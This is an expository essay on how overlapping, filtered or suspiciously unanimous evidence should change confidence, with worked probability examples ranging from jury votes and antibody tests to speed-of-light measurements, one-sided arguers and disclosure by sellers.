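As the jury grows, the probability that the majority reads the evidence correctly still approaches 1, but the probability that the verdict is correct approaches only the probability that the evidence is not misleading. Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely at first, the evidence points the right way 90% of the time in either case, and each juror reads it correctly 60% of the time. If twelve jurors all vote to convict, the probability of guilt is 89%, whereas on Condorcet's assumptions it would be over 99%. Even ten million unanimous jurors would raise it only to 90%, so no jury could be large enough to meet a 95% standard for conviction.

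In a very large jury of this kind, a 60–40 vote to convict is as informative as a unanimous one, because either vote shows how an ideal observer would read the evidence.

Shared influences don't always set a limit like this. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, in a very large group, the probability that the majority is wrong equals the probability that shared circumstances make each member more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose jurors are right 90% of the time in half of all cases and 60% of the time in the other half. Their votes have a correlation of 0.12, so the effective number of independent votes can't exceed about 8. Yet a large enough jury is almost always right, because its members are right more than half the time in both kinds of case.

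Now suppose that jurors are right 82% of the time in 84% of cases, but only 40% of the time in the other 16%, where the evidence is misleading. Their average accuracy and correlation are almost the same as before, but even an enormous jury is now wrong in 16% of cases. We therefore can't tell from the correlation alone whether more jurors would help. We also need to know how accurate jurors are when the evidence is misleading.

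### Is varied evidence always better?

According to the *variety-of-evidence thesis*, more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly, other things equal. The thesis seems to follow if overlap reduces the weight of evidence, but Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann found exceptions to it in the early 2000s.

In one model, a source is either reliable and always reports the truth, or unreliable and reports at random. Suppose an instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one gives a positive result 20% of the time, whatever the truth is. A hypothesis starts with a probability of 50%. One positive result from each of two such instruments raises it to 84%, but two positive results from the same instrument raise it to 88%.

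The repeated test does better because it also provides evidence about the instrument. After one positive result, there is a 38% chance that the instrument is reliable. A second positive raises that chance to 76%, because a random instrument would give two in a row only 4% of the time. With two instruments, each one's chance of being reliable rises only to 46%. The thesis fails whenever (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) is greater than one half, where *r* is the probability that a source is reliable and *a* is the probability that an unreliable source reports a positive. So it fails for sources that we don't trust much and that rarely give positive results by chance.

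Claveau (2013), in *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis*, objected that unreliable sources often don't behave at random. A badly calibrated scale, for example, is wrong in the same direction every time. In Claveau's version of the model, an unreliable source is biased and either always supports the hypothesis or always opposes it. Using the same numbers as before, the first positive result raises the probability of the hypothesis to 69%. Repeating the test on the same instrument leaves it there, because a reliable instrument and a positively biased one would both give the same answer again. A positive result from a second instrument raises it to 84%. On this assumption, positive results from two independent sources always support the hypothesis more than repeated positive results from one.

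The better assumption depends on the source. An instrument with a loose wire may give different results each time, so repeating the measurement helps reveal the fault. A witness with a grudge will probably tell the same story each time.

Barbara Osimani and Jürgen Landes proposed a third model, in which even reliable sources make mistakes, and unreliable ones are more likely to report a positive whether or not the hypothesis is true. The thesis fails here too, but the condition they derived means that a positive report from an *unreliable* source has a higher likelihood ratio than one from a reliable source. This could happen if, for example, a company's favorable studies were better evidence than independent ones. That is an odd sense of "unreliable", so this counterexample seems less worrying than Bovens and Hartmann's.

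### Testing the same thing twice

Evidence can also vary in what it tests. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier keep the biased sources but have them report on a *consequence* of the hypothesis instead of the hypothesis itself. A consequence is something more likely to hold if the hypothesis is true. Two reports can concern the same consequence or different ones, and their reliability can be shared or independent, which makes four combinations.

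Let *p* be the probability that a consequence holds if the hypothesis is true, *q* the probability that it holds if the hypothesis is false, and *r* the probability that a source is reliable. An unreliable source has a probability *α* of always reporting a positive, so the probability that a source has a positive bias is *b* = *α*(1 − *r*). The table gives the likelihood ratio of two positive reports for each combination. (Claveau and Grenier give the inverse of these ratios.) The last column gives the probability of the hypothesis when *p* = 0.5, *q* = 0, *r* = 0.5, *α* = 0.5 and the prior odds are even.

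| Consequence tested | Reliability | Likelihood ratio | Probability in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Shared | (*pr* + *b*) / (*qr* + *b*) | 67% |
| Same | Independent | (*pr*² + 2*prb* + *b*²) / (*qr*² + 2*qrb* + *b*²) | 83% |
| Different | Shared | (*p*²*r* + *b*) / (*q*²*r* + *b*) | 60% |
| Different | Independent | ((*pr* + *b*) / (*qr* + *b*))² | 80% |

Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease. Half the people with the disease produce antibody X, and half produce antibody Y, independently of each other. Nobody without the disease produces either one. A laboratory reports that the patient has X, which raises the probability of disease to 67%. The doctor can ask a second, unrelated laboratory to test for X again or to test for Y. A positive result for Y would make the evidence more varied, but it would raise the probability to 80%, while a second positive result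 for X would raise it to 83%.

The weight of the second positive depends on how much more likely it is in a sick patient than in a healthy one. In a healthy patient, either test comes back positive only if the second laboratory has a positive bias, and the probability of that is 25%. In a sick patient, the first report raises the probability that X is present from 50% to 75%, so a second test for X comes back positive 62.5% of the time. The first report does not change the probability that a sick patient also has Y, so a test for Y comes back positive only 50% of the time. The second report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2.5 if it concerns X and 2 if it concerns Y. Multiplying these by the first report's ratio of 2 gives joint ratios of 5 and 4.

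The presence of X would prove the disease, so after the first report of X the main remaining doubt is whether the laboratory was right. A second test for X addresses that doubt directly. A test for Y is less useful because many people with the disease would not have Y.

According to Claveau and Grenier's general condition, independent sources do better by testing different consequences only if

(*r*² + 2*rb*)*pq* + *b*²(*p* + *q* − 1) > 0

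When *q* is zero, the first term is zero and the second is negative for any *p* below 1. So if a consequence never occurs when the hypothesis is false but sometimes fails to occur when it is true, testing the same consequence again is always better in this model, however reliable the sources are. More generally, the thesis can fail only if *p* + *q* is less than 1. In medical terms, the consequence is then more specific than sensitive, meaning that healthy people lack it more reliably than sick people have it. Claveau and Grenier cite a review that found this to be the more common pattern among medical screening tests.

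Independent reliability, by contrast, always helps. In the example, it raises the probability from 67% to 83% when both tests are for X, and from 60% to 80% when they are for different antibodies. The doctor should therefore certainly decide to use a second laboratory before choosing which antibody it should test for.

A second positive report from the same laboratory lowers the doctor's confidence from 67% to 60%, because a laboratory that finds both X and Y begins to look like one that reports positive results regardless of the truth. Claveau and Grenier give an example with better sources, each 75% likely to be reliable, where a second positive report from a shared source lowers the probability of the hypothesis from 79% to 67%.

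Claveau and Grenier surveyed all the permitted values of *p*, *q*, *r* and *α* to see how common such failures are. Testing the same consequence was better in 28% of the space when reliability was shared and 18% when it was independent. These figures do not estimate how often the thesis fails in practice, because real cases are not spread evenly over the possible values. Claveau and Grenier still recommend the thesis as a rule of thumb.

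### Degrees of independence

Real sources are usually only partly independent, and such cases seemed to cause more trouble for the thesis. Claveau introduced a scale from fully shared to fully independent reliability and found that a small step toward independence sometimes weakens the evidence, although moving all the way from one end to the other always strengthens it. The weakening occurred only for sources with less than about a one in five chance of being reliable. Claveau and Grenier then applied the scale to their richer model and found that the weakening could occur even for highly reliable sources.

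In *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, Landes (2020) traced the problem to Claveau's scale itself, which sometimes produces negative probabilities. For example, two sources might each have a 12.5% chance of being reliable and, if unreliable, a 97.5% chance of favoring the hypothesis. One tenth of the way along the scale, the probability that the first source is biased for the hypothesis and the second against it is about −0.15%, which is impossible for any real pair of sources.

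Landes proposed a simpler scale that treats a partly independent pair of sources as a weighted mixture of a fully shared pair and a fully independent one. If the weight on independence is 30%, the probability of each combination of reliable and biased sources is 70% of its probability in the shared case plus 30% of its probability in the independent case. This keeps all the probabilities valid, and more independence always strengthens the evidence in Claveau's original model.

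This is a good defense against the problem that degrees of independence seemed to create, but it doesn't answer the other counterexamples. The failures Bovens and Hartmann identified still occur on the new scale, as Landes acknowledges. The antibody example also still holds, because it compares a completely shared consequence with two completely separate ones and doesn't use a scale.

### Different materials, dependent clues

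Most scientists who look for independent evidence choose methods that use different equipment or rest on different theories, rather than calculating how much their arguments overlap. Stegenga and Menon call this kind of independence *ontic independence*. Avery's six tests lacked it because they all relied on one purification.

Stegenga and Menon also invent a murder case in which the clues have ontic but not probabilistic independence. Half the suspects come from La Jolla. The police find a blond hair and some type A blood, both of which must be the murderer's. Among the La Jolla suspects, 60% have blond hair and 60% have type A blood, compared with 40% and 40% of the others. Each clue alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%, and multiplying their likelihood ratios would give 69% for the two together. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both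 blond hair and type A blood, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together actually lower the probability from 50% to 33%.

The methods for analyzing hair and blood have little in common, and both results are accurate. The clues are probabilistically dependent because hair color and blood type happen to be related in a particular way among the suspects. Someone might object that the clues are not ontically independent either, since something must connect hair and blood in this group. Stegenga and Menon answer that this changes the meaning of "ontically independent". People usually regard a light microscope and an electron microscope as independent whatever they are looking at, but the objection makes ontic independence depend on the hypothesis and the details of the case, as probabilistic independence already does.

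Stegenga and Menon prove that conditional independence would rule out a case like this, but they point out that researchers often cannot know whether their evidence is conditionally independent. Schupbach avoids this difficulty by asking which rival explanation a new test could rule out. Even with conditional independence, Stegenga and Menon's proof guarantees only that a second piece of supporting evidence adds some support, which may be very little.

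### When reports pass through other people

Probability theory can correct for overlap exactly when there are only a few sources and their connections are known. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) gives the example of two friends, Alex and Jessie, who both say there will be a thunderstorm tomorrow. The calculation assumes that a storm has a prior probability of 50%, that weather forecasts are right 80% of the time, and that each friend passes on a forecast correctly 80% of the time. Alex's report raises the probability of a storm to 68%. Jessie's report raises it to 82% if she heard a different forecast, but only to 76% if she heard the same one. Even a hundred friends who all heard that forecast could not raise the probability above 80%, because the forecast itself is right only 80% of the time.

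Jessie's report still helps even if she and Alex heard the same forecast, because Alex might have misheard it. Simple rules tend to miss this. Some argumentation theorists have proposed that a set of convergent arguments is only as strong as its strongest member. By that rule, Jessie's report would add nothing even if she had heard a separate forecast, and neither would the reports of a thousand other witnesses who were each slightly less reliable than Alex.

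The calculation uses a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows connect each event to the things that directly affect it. Each event has a table that gives its probability for every combination of states of those things. Pilditch and colleagues argue that this method fails when a third person passes on what the others said. Suppose you hear only from Danny, who has talked to both Alex and Jessie. Danny has a 70% chance of predicting a storm if both friends predict one, 50% if they disagree, and 30% if neither does. If Danny predicts a storm, the probability of one rises to 57%, whether the friends heard one forecast or two.

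The two cases match in Pilditch and colleagues' example because Danny's chance of predicting a storm rises in equal steps, from 30% to 50% to 70%, with each friend who predicts one. Danny's prediction therefore depends only on how many friends predict a storm on average, which is the same in both cases. Pilditch and colleagues explain the match by saying that Danny has the same table in both cases, but that isn't enough to produce it. If Danny instead predicts a storm only when both friends do, the table is still the same in both cases, yet the network gives 82% for separate forecasts and 76% for a shared one, exactly as it did when you heard from the friends directly.

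Their point about where the table comes from is stronger. Someone has to supply the table, and it has to describe what Danny actually does with the two reports. If Danny knows that the friends heard the same forecast and has already allowed for that, you would be wrong to allow for it again, but if Danny doesn't know, someone still needs to make the correction. The network represents your beliefs about Danny, but it doesn't model how Danny forms beliefs or decides what to say.

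Overlap is harder to account for in larger groups, where people rarely know who else their sources have talked to. News can also travel in a circle and return to the person who started it, which a standard Bayesian network cannot represent. Even in idealized groups where everyone reasons perfectly and knows all the connections, the calculations quickly become too large to carry out. Researchers who simulate such groups therefore often let each person treat all sources as independent. The simulated people then count the same evidence more than once and become more confident than it justifies.

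## When more agreement should lower confidence

In the antibody example, a second positive report from the same laboratory lowered the doctor's confidence because it made the laboratory look biased. Agreement among separate tests or witnesses can also lower confidence if there is a small chance that something has gone wrong with all of them. Such a *hidden failure* is an unnoticed condition that makes all the evidence point one way whatever the truth is. Gunn and colleagues (2016) calculated how rare a hidden failure can be and still matter in *Too good to be true*.

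### A pot that tests positive too often

Their simplest example is a Roman clay pot dug up in Britain, which is equally likely to come from Britain or Italy. British clay contains a trace element, and a laboratory test for it is right 70% of the time, so it comes back positive for 70% of British pots and 30% of Italian ones. But 1% of pots, half of them British, come from potters who added the element themselves. These contaminated pots test positive 90% of the time wherever they come from. The probability of *n* positive results in a row is therefore

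0.99 × 0.7^*n* + 0.01 × 0.9^*n* for a British pot, and

0.99 × 0.3^*n* + 0.01 × 0.9^*n* for an Italian one.

| Positive results in a row | Probability of British origin, ignoring contamination | Probability of British origin, allowing for it | Probability of contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 2% |
| 3 | 93% | 91% | 4% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 95% | 7% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 90% | 20% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 62% | 75% |

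Confidence that the pot is British peaks after five positive results and then falls back toward 50%. An ordinary British pot tests positive twenty times in a row less than 0.1% of the time, while a contaminated pot does so 12% of the time. Contaminated pots are rare, but they make up three quarters of the pots that test positive all twenty times, and half of the contaminated pots are Italian.

A few negative results would raise confidence that the pot is British. The probability is 90% if all ten tests are positive, 97% if nine are, and almost 99% if eight are, because a contaminated pot would rarely test negative twice.

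### Witnesses and judges

Gunn and colleagues then apply the model to police line-ups. In an experiment with a simulated crime, witnesses picked out the culprit 52% of the time when he was present. When he was absent, 80% of them picked someone, so an innocent suspect in a line-up of six had about a 13.3% chance of being chosen. Gunn and colleagues assume that 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out or the staff steer witnesses toward him. In those line-ups, each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not he is guilty.

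If the odds of guilt start even, one identification raises the probability of guilt to 79%, and three raise it to a peak of 94%, so no number of unanimous witnesses can give 95% certainty. The probability then falls to 59% with ten witnesses and 52% with thirteen. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, confidence peaks after five witnesses, and ten are less convincing than three.

A post on a statistics blog, *Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince*, doubted this. Its author suspected that the result depended on an assumption of independence, and objected that the paper had no data on real police line-ups. The 52% and 80% figures do come from an experiment, but the 1% and 90% figures are guesses.

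Unanimity is suspicious only if honest witnesses would probably have disagreed, so the result depends on the model's assumption that each witness to a guilty suspect has an independent 52% chance of identifying him. Suppose instead that in half of all cases every witness has a good view and a 95% chance of identifying him, while in the other half every witness has a poor view and a 9% chance. The average is still 52%, but ten unanimous identifications now make guilt 99% probable instead of 59%.

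Gunn and colleagues also use the model to interpret a rule in the Talmud about the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court. Twenty-three judges heard most capital cases, and a conviction needed at least thirteen votes, but if all the judges found the defendant guilty, he went free. They use estimates from modern juries that a juror votes to convict a guilty defendant 75% of the time and an innocent one 14% of the time. In a biased trial, they assume the chance of a vote to convict is 95%, whether or not the defendant is guilty. If 1% of trials are biased and half of defendants are guilty, a vote of 18 to 5 makes guilt almost certain. The probability of guilt falls to 95% at 21 to 2, 79% at 22 to 1, and 59% when the vote is unanimous.

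The Talmud gives a different reason for the rule. The court had to postpone sentencing until the next day "in hope of finding new points in favour of the defence". A commenter on the blog post objected that people generally take the passage to mean that a court should stay open to new evidence, not that a unanimous verdict is wrong. The calculation shows that the rule could have protected innocent people, but it is weak evidence that the rabbis were thinking about improbable agreement.

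### When confidence falls below its starting point

In these examples, confidence drops from its peak but never falls below its level before any evidence, because a biased line-up is equally common for guilty and innocent suspects. Discovering the bias would therefore only return us to even odds. As long as the line-up might have been fair, the identifications still count a little toward guilt.

For agreement to become evidence against a conclusion, the failure has to be more common when the conclusion is false. Suppose that 2% of line-ups with an innocent suspect are biased and none with a guilty one are, perhaps because police with the wrong man have little other evidence and are more tempted to steer the witnesses. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, the overall rate of bias is still 1%. Three identifications now give an 89% probability of guilt, seven give 52%, eight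 give 38%, and ten give 17%. The agreement of all ten witnesses is therefore a reason to think the suspect is probably innocent.

The effect on confidence also depends on how the test fails. Gunn and colleagues note that if 80% of contaminated pots were British, confidence would settle at 80% instead of 50%. If the test still worked slightly on contaminated pots, confidence would fall for a while and then rise toward certainty, because enough results from even a poor test settle the question.

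In this model, confidence can fall only if full agreement is more likely under the failure than when the conclusion is true and nothing has gone wrong. Each positive result multiplies the odds of a contaminated pot against an ordinary British one by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, so after enough of them contamination becomes the better explanation. The witness example does not meet this condition, because witnesses with a good view agree more reliably than witnesses at a biased line-up.

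More agreement shouldn't lower confidence when the tests would nearly always agree if the conclusion were true. Cryptographic software often uses the Rabin–Miller test to check whether a number is prime. A prime passes every round, while a composite number (one with smaller factors) passes each round at most a quarter of the time. After 64 rounds, the chance of accepting a composite should be at most 2^−128. But a memory error could make the program accept every number, and Gunn and colleagues put the chance of this at about 2.6 × 10^−13 for a program that stays in ordinary memory for a month.

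A prime would pass every round of a primality test, so a long run of passes is not a sign of a fault. Another pass never lowers confidence, but additional passes eventually stop raising it. After about 21 rounds, a memory error is more likely than bad luck to make the program accept a composite number. The risk of accepting a composite remains more than 2^80 times the intended risk, however many rounds the program runs.

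### Evidence that would be easy to improve

Confidence can also fall when every study is unbiased and their errors are independent. Chikina and Pegden (2022), in *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence*, imagine a village museum that displays photographs of animals said to live in a nearby forest. If the museum has no photographs of some animal, perhaps nobody has looked for it. If it has twenty photographs of another animal, all blurry, many people have looked, and somebody would probably have taken a clear photograph if the animal existed. Another blurry photograph is some evidence that the animal exists, but it also suggests that more people have searched without getting a clear photograph.

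In their mathematical model, the number of studies of a hypothesis depends on how interested researchers are in it, which readers do not know. Readers see only the positive results. In their main example, a weak study comes out positive 20% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 5% of the time if it is false, so on its own it has a likelihood ratio of 4. A strong study comes out positive 90% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 1% if it is false. Chikina and Pegden prove that if the level of interest follows a gamma distribution, a common choice for quantities that cannot be negative, each new weak result *lowers* the probability of the hypothesis whenever the variance of that distribution is large enough compared with its mean. With these figures it has to be about 3.5 times the mean. (They give 3.7, because of a slip in one of the numbers.)

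Suppose the hypothesis starts at 50%, and researchers attempt ten studies of each kind on average, but interest varies widely, following an exponential distribution. If no positive results appear, the probability falls to 12%, because a true hypothesis would probably have produced some. With one weak result, it is 7%, and with two it is 4%. For a reader who already knew the level of interest, each weak result would instead multiply the odds by 4, because it would add no information about interest.

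The paradox disappears if researchers publish their failures too. It is unlikely to arise when strong studies would be very expensive or unethical, since nobody would expect to see any. Chikina and Pegden warn against dismissing evidence just because someone can imagine better evidence. But they think indirect evidence calls for caution when people could easily check the claim directly. Ten indirect signs that a second-hand computer works are not very reassuring if nobody reports having switched it on.

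### Measurements that agreed too closely

Random error should make measurements differ by a predictable amount, so measurements that differ by much less can be suspicious. Gregor Mendel's pea-breeding experiments are a famous example. If a cross should produce three yellow peas for every green one, the number of yellow peas in a sample of 8,000 has a standard deviation of about 39 around the expected 6,000. A long series of results that all came much closer than this would be hard to explain by luck. Gunn and colleagues mention that Mendel's results matched his predictions so well that their authenticity has been controversial since the early twentieth century. The close match is a much stronger reason to doubt his reported numbers than his theory, and the ratios he predicted were right.

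The agreed value for the speed of light was wrong. *Escape from Zanzibar* (Isaac 2022) describes a measurement published in 1935 that gave 299,774 kilometers per second, with an uncertainty of 6. Three later measurements, from 1937 to 1941, had uncertainties of 10 to 15, but all were within 3 of the 1935 value. In 1942 the physicist Raymond Birge recommended 299,776, with an uncertainty of only 4. The true value is about 17 higher. During the war, engineers who guided British bombers by radar noticed that the official figure caused systematic errors, and more precise measurements soon replaced it.

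Looking back in 1957, Birge noted that eight results from six investigators, using four completely different methods, had agreed about twice as well as their stated errors implied. He thought that experimenters whose early results were far from the accepted value had searched for errors until they got close to it. "Then he stops!" Birge wrote of such an investigator. If experimenters stop at that point, close agreement is very likely whether or not the accepted value is right, so it meets the condition for a hidden failure. Birge had contributed to the problem. He proposed 299,776 in 1934, and he got the small uncertainty for the 1935 measurement by excluding observations he considered bad. With all the observations included, the true value is less than one and a half standard deviations from the result.

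Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, discuss another case, the measurement of how far certain particle decays violate a symmetry between matter and antimatter. Six measurements before 1973 agreed reasonably well, but later, more accurate ones differed from their average by about seven standard deviations. Nobody had found an explanation in the experimental procedures. Isaac cites their work for a wider pattern in which recommended values of physical constants often move outside the uncertainty ranges physicists had previously given them.

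Excessive agreement can have causes other than a shared expectation. Schaefer (2007), in *A Problem with the Clustering of Recent Measures of the Distance*, studied estimates of the distance to the Large Magellanic Cloud, a nearby galaxy. Astronomers express such distances on a logarithmic scale, where a difference of 0.1 is about 5% of the distance. Estimates before 2001 ranged from 18.1 to 18.8. In 2001 a well-publicized Hubble Space Telescope project settled on 18.50, with an uncertainty of 0.10. Of 31 estimates from 2003 to 2007, 21 were within half their own stated uncertainty of 18.50, when only about 12 should have been.

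Schaefer blamed a bandwagon effect. He found little overlap in data or methods among the 31 papers, and the same overlap had existed before 2001, when the estimates were widely scattered. Estimates for the Small Magellanic Cloud, which the Hubble project had not covered, did not cluster in the same way, although he had only five recent ones. De Grijs, Wicker and Bono (2014) collected 233 estimates in *Clustering of Local Group distances* and disagreed with him. They concluded that strong publication bias was unlikely to be the main cause, and that astronomers had relied on much the same stars, methods and calibrations.

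The two explanations have much the same practical consequence. De Grijs and his coauthors recommended 18.49 with an uncertainty of 0.09, almost exactly the 2001 result. Schaefer also thought 18.50 was reasonable, but that its uncertainty was still about 0.10, not the 0.02 that another astronomer had obtained by averaging 14 recent estimates. In this case, the excessive agreement was a reason to be less confident in the precision of the estimate, but hardly a reason to change it.

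The same question has come up about the share of the universe's ordinary matter that was helium shortly after the Big Bang. Husain, de Grijs and Bono (2026), in *Fifty years of primordial helium abundances*, found that many of the 143 published values reused the same observations, so there are fewer independent measurements than published values. But six studies from 2018 to 2022 used separate data and all gave values of around 24.5% to 24.7%, close to the figure cosmologists infer from the radiation left over from the Big Bang. Husain and colleagues think six independent analyses are unlikely to agree so closely by chance, and suggest that shared assumptions or a bias toward the expected value may have contributed. This seems premature, because six accurate measurements would also agree. Showing that the agreement is excessive would require comparing it with the studies' stated uncertainties,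 as Schaefer did.

Physicists can prevent Birge's problem with *blind analysis*, in which they analyze data that someone has shifted by an amount they don't know. They can't tell when their result matches the accepted value, so they can't stop searching for errors at that point. Isaac describes how physicists at Fermilab, an American laboratory, used this method to measure the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. An outsider changed the rate of the clock that timed the data by a secret amount, and six groups each analyzed the data with an additional hidden shift of their own. The physicists removed the groups' shifts only when every group had finished, and they learned the true clock rate only after comparing the results and deciding to publish.

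## Arguments found by looking for them

Birge's experimenters stopped looking for errors once their result matched the accepted value. People who argue for a conclusion can keep looking until they have enough arguments. *One-sided search* is looking for and reporting only arguments that favor a conclusion already chosen. The buyer who had five reasons for a new computer by dinner may well have searched this way. To judge the list, a listener has to ask how many reasons the same search would have produced if the purchase were a mistake.

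### Ten places to look

Suppose there are ten possible arguments for a conclusion. Each has a 30% chance of looking good if the conclusion is true and a 20% chance if it is false, independently of the others. An advocate examines all ten and presents the three that look good.

A listener who forgets the other seven multiplies three likelihood ratios of 1.5 and gets 3.4. But an argument that turns out not to look good is evidence too. This happens with a probability of 0.7 if the conclusion is true and 0.8 if it is false, so each failure has a ratio of 0.875. The correct figure is

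1.5³ × 0.875⁷ ≈ 1.3

Starting from even odds, that makes the conclusion 57% probable, not 77%. If only one argument looks good, the ratio is 1.5 × 0.875⁹, or about 0.45, and the probability falls to 31%. On average, the search would find three good-looking arguments if the conclusion were true and two if it were false, so finding only one is evidence against the conclusion, even though that argument favors it.

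Suppose an advocate can keep looking for arguments forever, stops after finding three that look good, and doesn't mention the failures. This search always succeeds, whether or not the conclusion is true. The likelihood ratio of the three arguments is therefore 1, and they should not change anyone's confidence in the conclusion.

The problem comes from the unreported failures, not from the advocate's stopping rule. If the advocate reports them, three successes in ten tries have a ratio of 1.3, the same as before. Three successes in five tries have a ratio of 2.6, and three in twenty have a ratio of 0.35. The length of the search is informative because false conclusions take longer to support, with an average of fifteen tries compared with ten for true ones.

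Real advocates run out of time or ideas, so their arguments still provide some evidence even when they hide their failures. Suppose everyone knows that an advocate wanted three arguments and would have given up after five tries. Three arguments then have a ratio of 2.8. The ratio falls to 1.9 with a limit of ten tries, 1.2 with twenty, and 1.001 with fifty.

Listeners often don't know how hard the advocate looked. In the last column of this table, the advocate examined either ten or forty possible arguments, with equal probability whether or not the conclusion is true, and reported every one that succeeded. The conclusion starts at even odds.

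| Arguments reported | Probability, ignoring failures | Probability, if ten were examined | Probability, if it was ten or forty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 31% | 31% |
| 2 | 69% | 44% | 43% |
| 3 | 77% | 57% | 55% |
| 4 | 84% | 69% | 60% |
| 5 | 88% | 80% | 49% |
| 6 | 92% | 87% | 29% |
| 7 | 94% | 92% | 21% |

When the listener knows that the advocate examined ten possible arguments, each additional one that supports the conclusion raises confidence. When the listener isn't sure whether the advocate examined ten or forty, the fifth supporting argument lowers confidence, and by the sixth the conclusion is much less probable than before anyone argued for it. Six would be a lot to find among ten, so the advocate probably examined forty. But forty should yield about twelve supporting arguments if the conclusion is true and eight if it is false, so finding only six is evidence against it.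 Confidence recovers if the advocate presents enough arguments, reaching 76% with twelve. Chikina and Pegden's blurry photographs are similar, since each new one suggests that more people have been looking.

### The clever arguer

In *The Bottom Line*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines an auction of two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. A clever arguer offers to work for whichever owner pays more, and the owner of box B outbids the other. The arguer writes at the bottom of a page that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with signs in its favor. Box B has a blue stamp, for example, and blue stamps are more common on boxes with diamonds. The arguer leaves out every sign that favors box A.

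Yudkowsky points out that the sentence at the bottom is evidence only of who paid more. The arguer would have written it whatever the signs were, so nothing added above it can make it more reliable. He contrasts this with a curious person who lists all the signs first and then works out from them that box B has an 85% chance of containing the diamond, a number that would have changed if the signs had been different.

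This is right about the arguer's conclusion, but a listener can still learn from the arguments. The blue stamp is real, and box B might not have had one. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky illustrates the listener's problem with a coin that is equally likely to favor heads or tails, and lands on the favored side two thirds of the time. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Yudkowsky answers that the probability that the coin favors heads could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

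If the speaker had decided beforehand to report those three flips however they landed, the probability that the coin favors heads is 89%. If the speaker wanted to report three heads and picked them at random from all the heads, the probability is 59%, since even a coin that favors tails gives at least three heads in ten flips 70% of the time. If the speaker reported every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability is 6%. The listener therefore has to consider how likely this speaker was to give this report, rather than how likely the three heads were.

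In the discussion below the essay, Yudkowsky wrote that a listener's confidence should rise with each point the arguer makes, because each point rules out the possibility that the arguer had fewer, and then drop when the arguer stops, because there are no more to come. The model with ten possible arguments behaves this way. Confidence starts at 50% and rises to 52% after one argument, 58% after two and 66% after three, as long as the arguer might still have more. If the arguer stops after the third, confidence drops to 57%.

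If the arguer had had nothing to say, confidence would have fallen to 21%. That was unlikely, and the small chance of a large fall exactly balances the large chance of a small rise. This answers one reader's objection that a sensible person cannot expect to become more confident, since anyone who expected that should be more confident already. Another reader noted that listeners don't always have to wait for the end, because most people begin with their best points and a weak opening is therefore a bad sign.

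Yudkowsky warns against using this as an excuse to dismiss unwelcome arguments. Someone who already knows the best arguments for their own side learns nothing new when an opponent leaves them out, so they can't assume that the opponent's one-sided case hides more support for their view. A one-sided case is most likely to mislead people who are new to a question and hear no other side.

### What silence reveals

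Economists have studied what happens when an interested party knows the facts and can withhold them but cannot lie. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, gives the example of a furnace salesman who shows a customer a chart of lifetime costs that favors one model. The customer can trust that chart and still wonder what other charts the salesman chose not to show.

In the simplest theory, customers can conclude that a seller who stays silent about a product's quality has the worst possible product. Suppose quality is a whole number from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and sellers can prove their number at no cost. If every seller kept quiet, customers would assume an average quality of 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 would do better to reveal it. Customers would then assume an average of 2 among the silent sellers, so sellers with a 3 would reveal it too. That would lower the average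 to 1.5, so sellers with a 2 would also speak up, leaving only those with a 1 with no reason to do so. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, trace this "unraveling" result to work by Viscusi, Grossman, Hart and Milgrom around 1980.

It depends on customers drawing the right conclusion at every step. When Jin and colleagues had people play this game, most senders with a 2 kept it secret, and they benefited because receivers guessed too high. Silence can also be a sign of high quality. *Silence is Safest* (Bond and Zeng, 2018) cites a finding that restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings do not display them, while those with slightly lower ratings do, to set themselves apart from worse ones.

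The same reasoning explains how someone can be damned by faint praise. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, imagine a mathematics teacher who writes a university reference for a pupil called James and says only that he is punctual and polite. Both are good qualities, so it seems that Bayes' theorem should never let them count against him. Harris and colleagues answer that the reader also learns what the teacher did not write. In their model a source can affirm something, deny it, or say nothing about it. Silence counts against a claim whenever

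P(silence | claim true) < P(silence | claim false)

Suppose the teacher would fail to mention James's mathematical ability 10% of the time if he were good at mathematics and 80% of the time if he were not, so the omission has a likelihood ratio of one eighth. If the remark about his punctuality has a ratio of 1.2 in his favor, the whole letter has a ratio of 0.15, and the probability that James is good at mathematics drops from 50% to 13%. A tutor who hardly knows James would probably not mention his mathematics either way, so the same letter from the tutor would raise the probability to 55%. If the teacher had already praised his mathematics, the remark about punctuality would not lower the probability, because the teacher would not have omitted his ability.

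Harris and colleagues found this pattern in an experiment with 95 students, although the difference between teacher and tutor was only just significant, on a one-sided test. In *James is polite and punctual (and useless)* (2013), they call the inference an implicit argument from ignorance. This argument is reasonable when the source would have known the missing fact and wanted to mention it, although people often list arguments from ignorance as fallacies.

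Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, extend the idea to weak arguments in general. They use a game with five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long. A contestant wants a judge to believe that the average length is above 5 inches, is allowed to show one stick, and chooses a 6-inch one. Suppose the lengths are whole numbers, all equally likely. If the contestant picked the stick at random, seeing it raises the probability that the average is above 5 inches from 47% to 54%. But if the contestant picked the longest stick, none of the others is longer than 6 inches, and the probability falls to 3%. Weak evidence should therefore backfire only if the listener expects the speaker to show the strongest evidence available. Among 723 participants, it backfired only with those who expected this.

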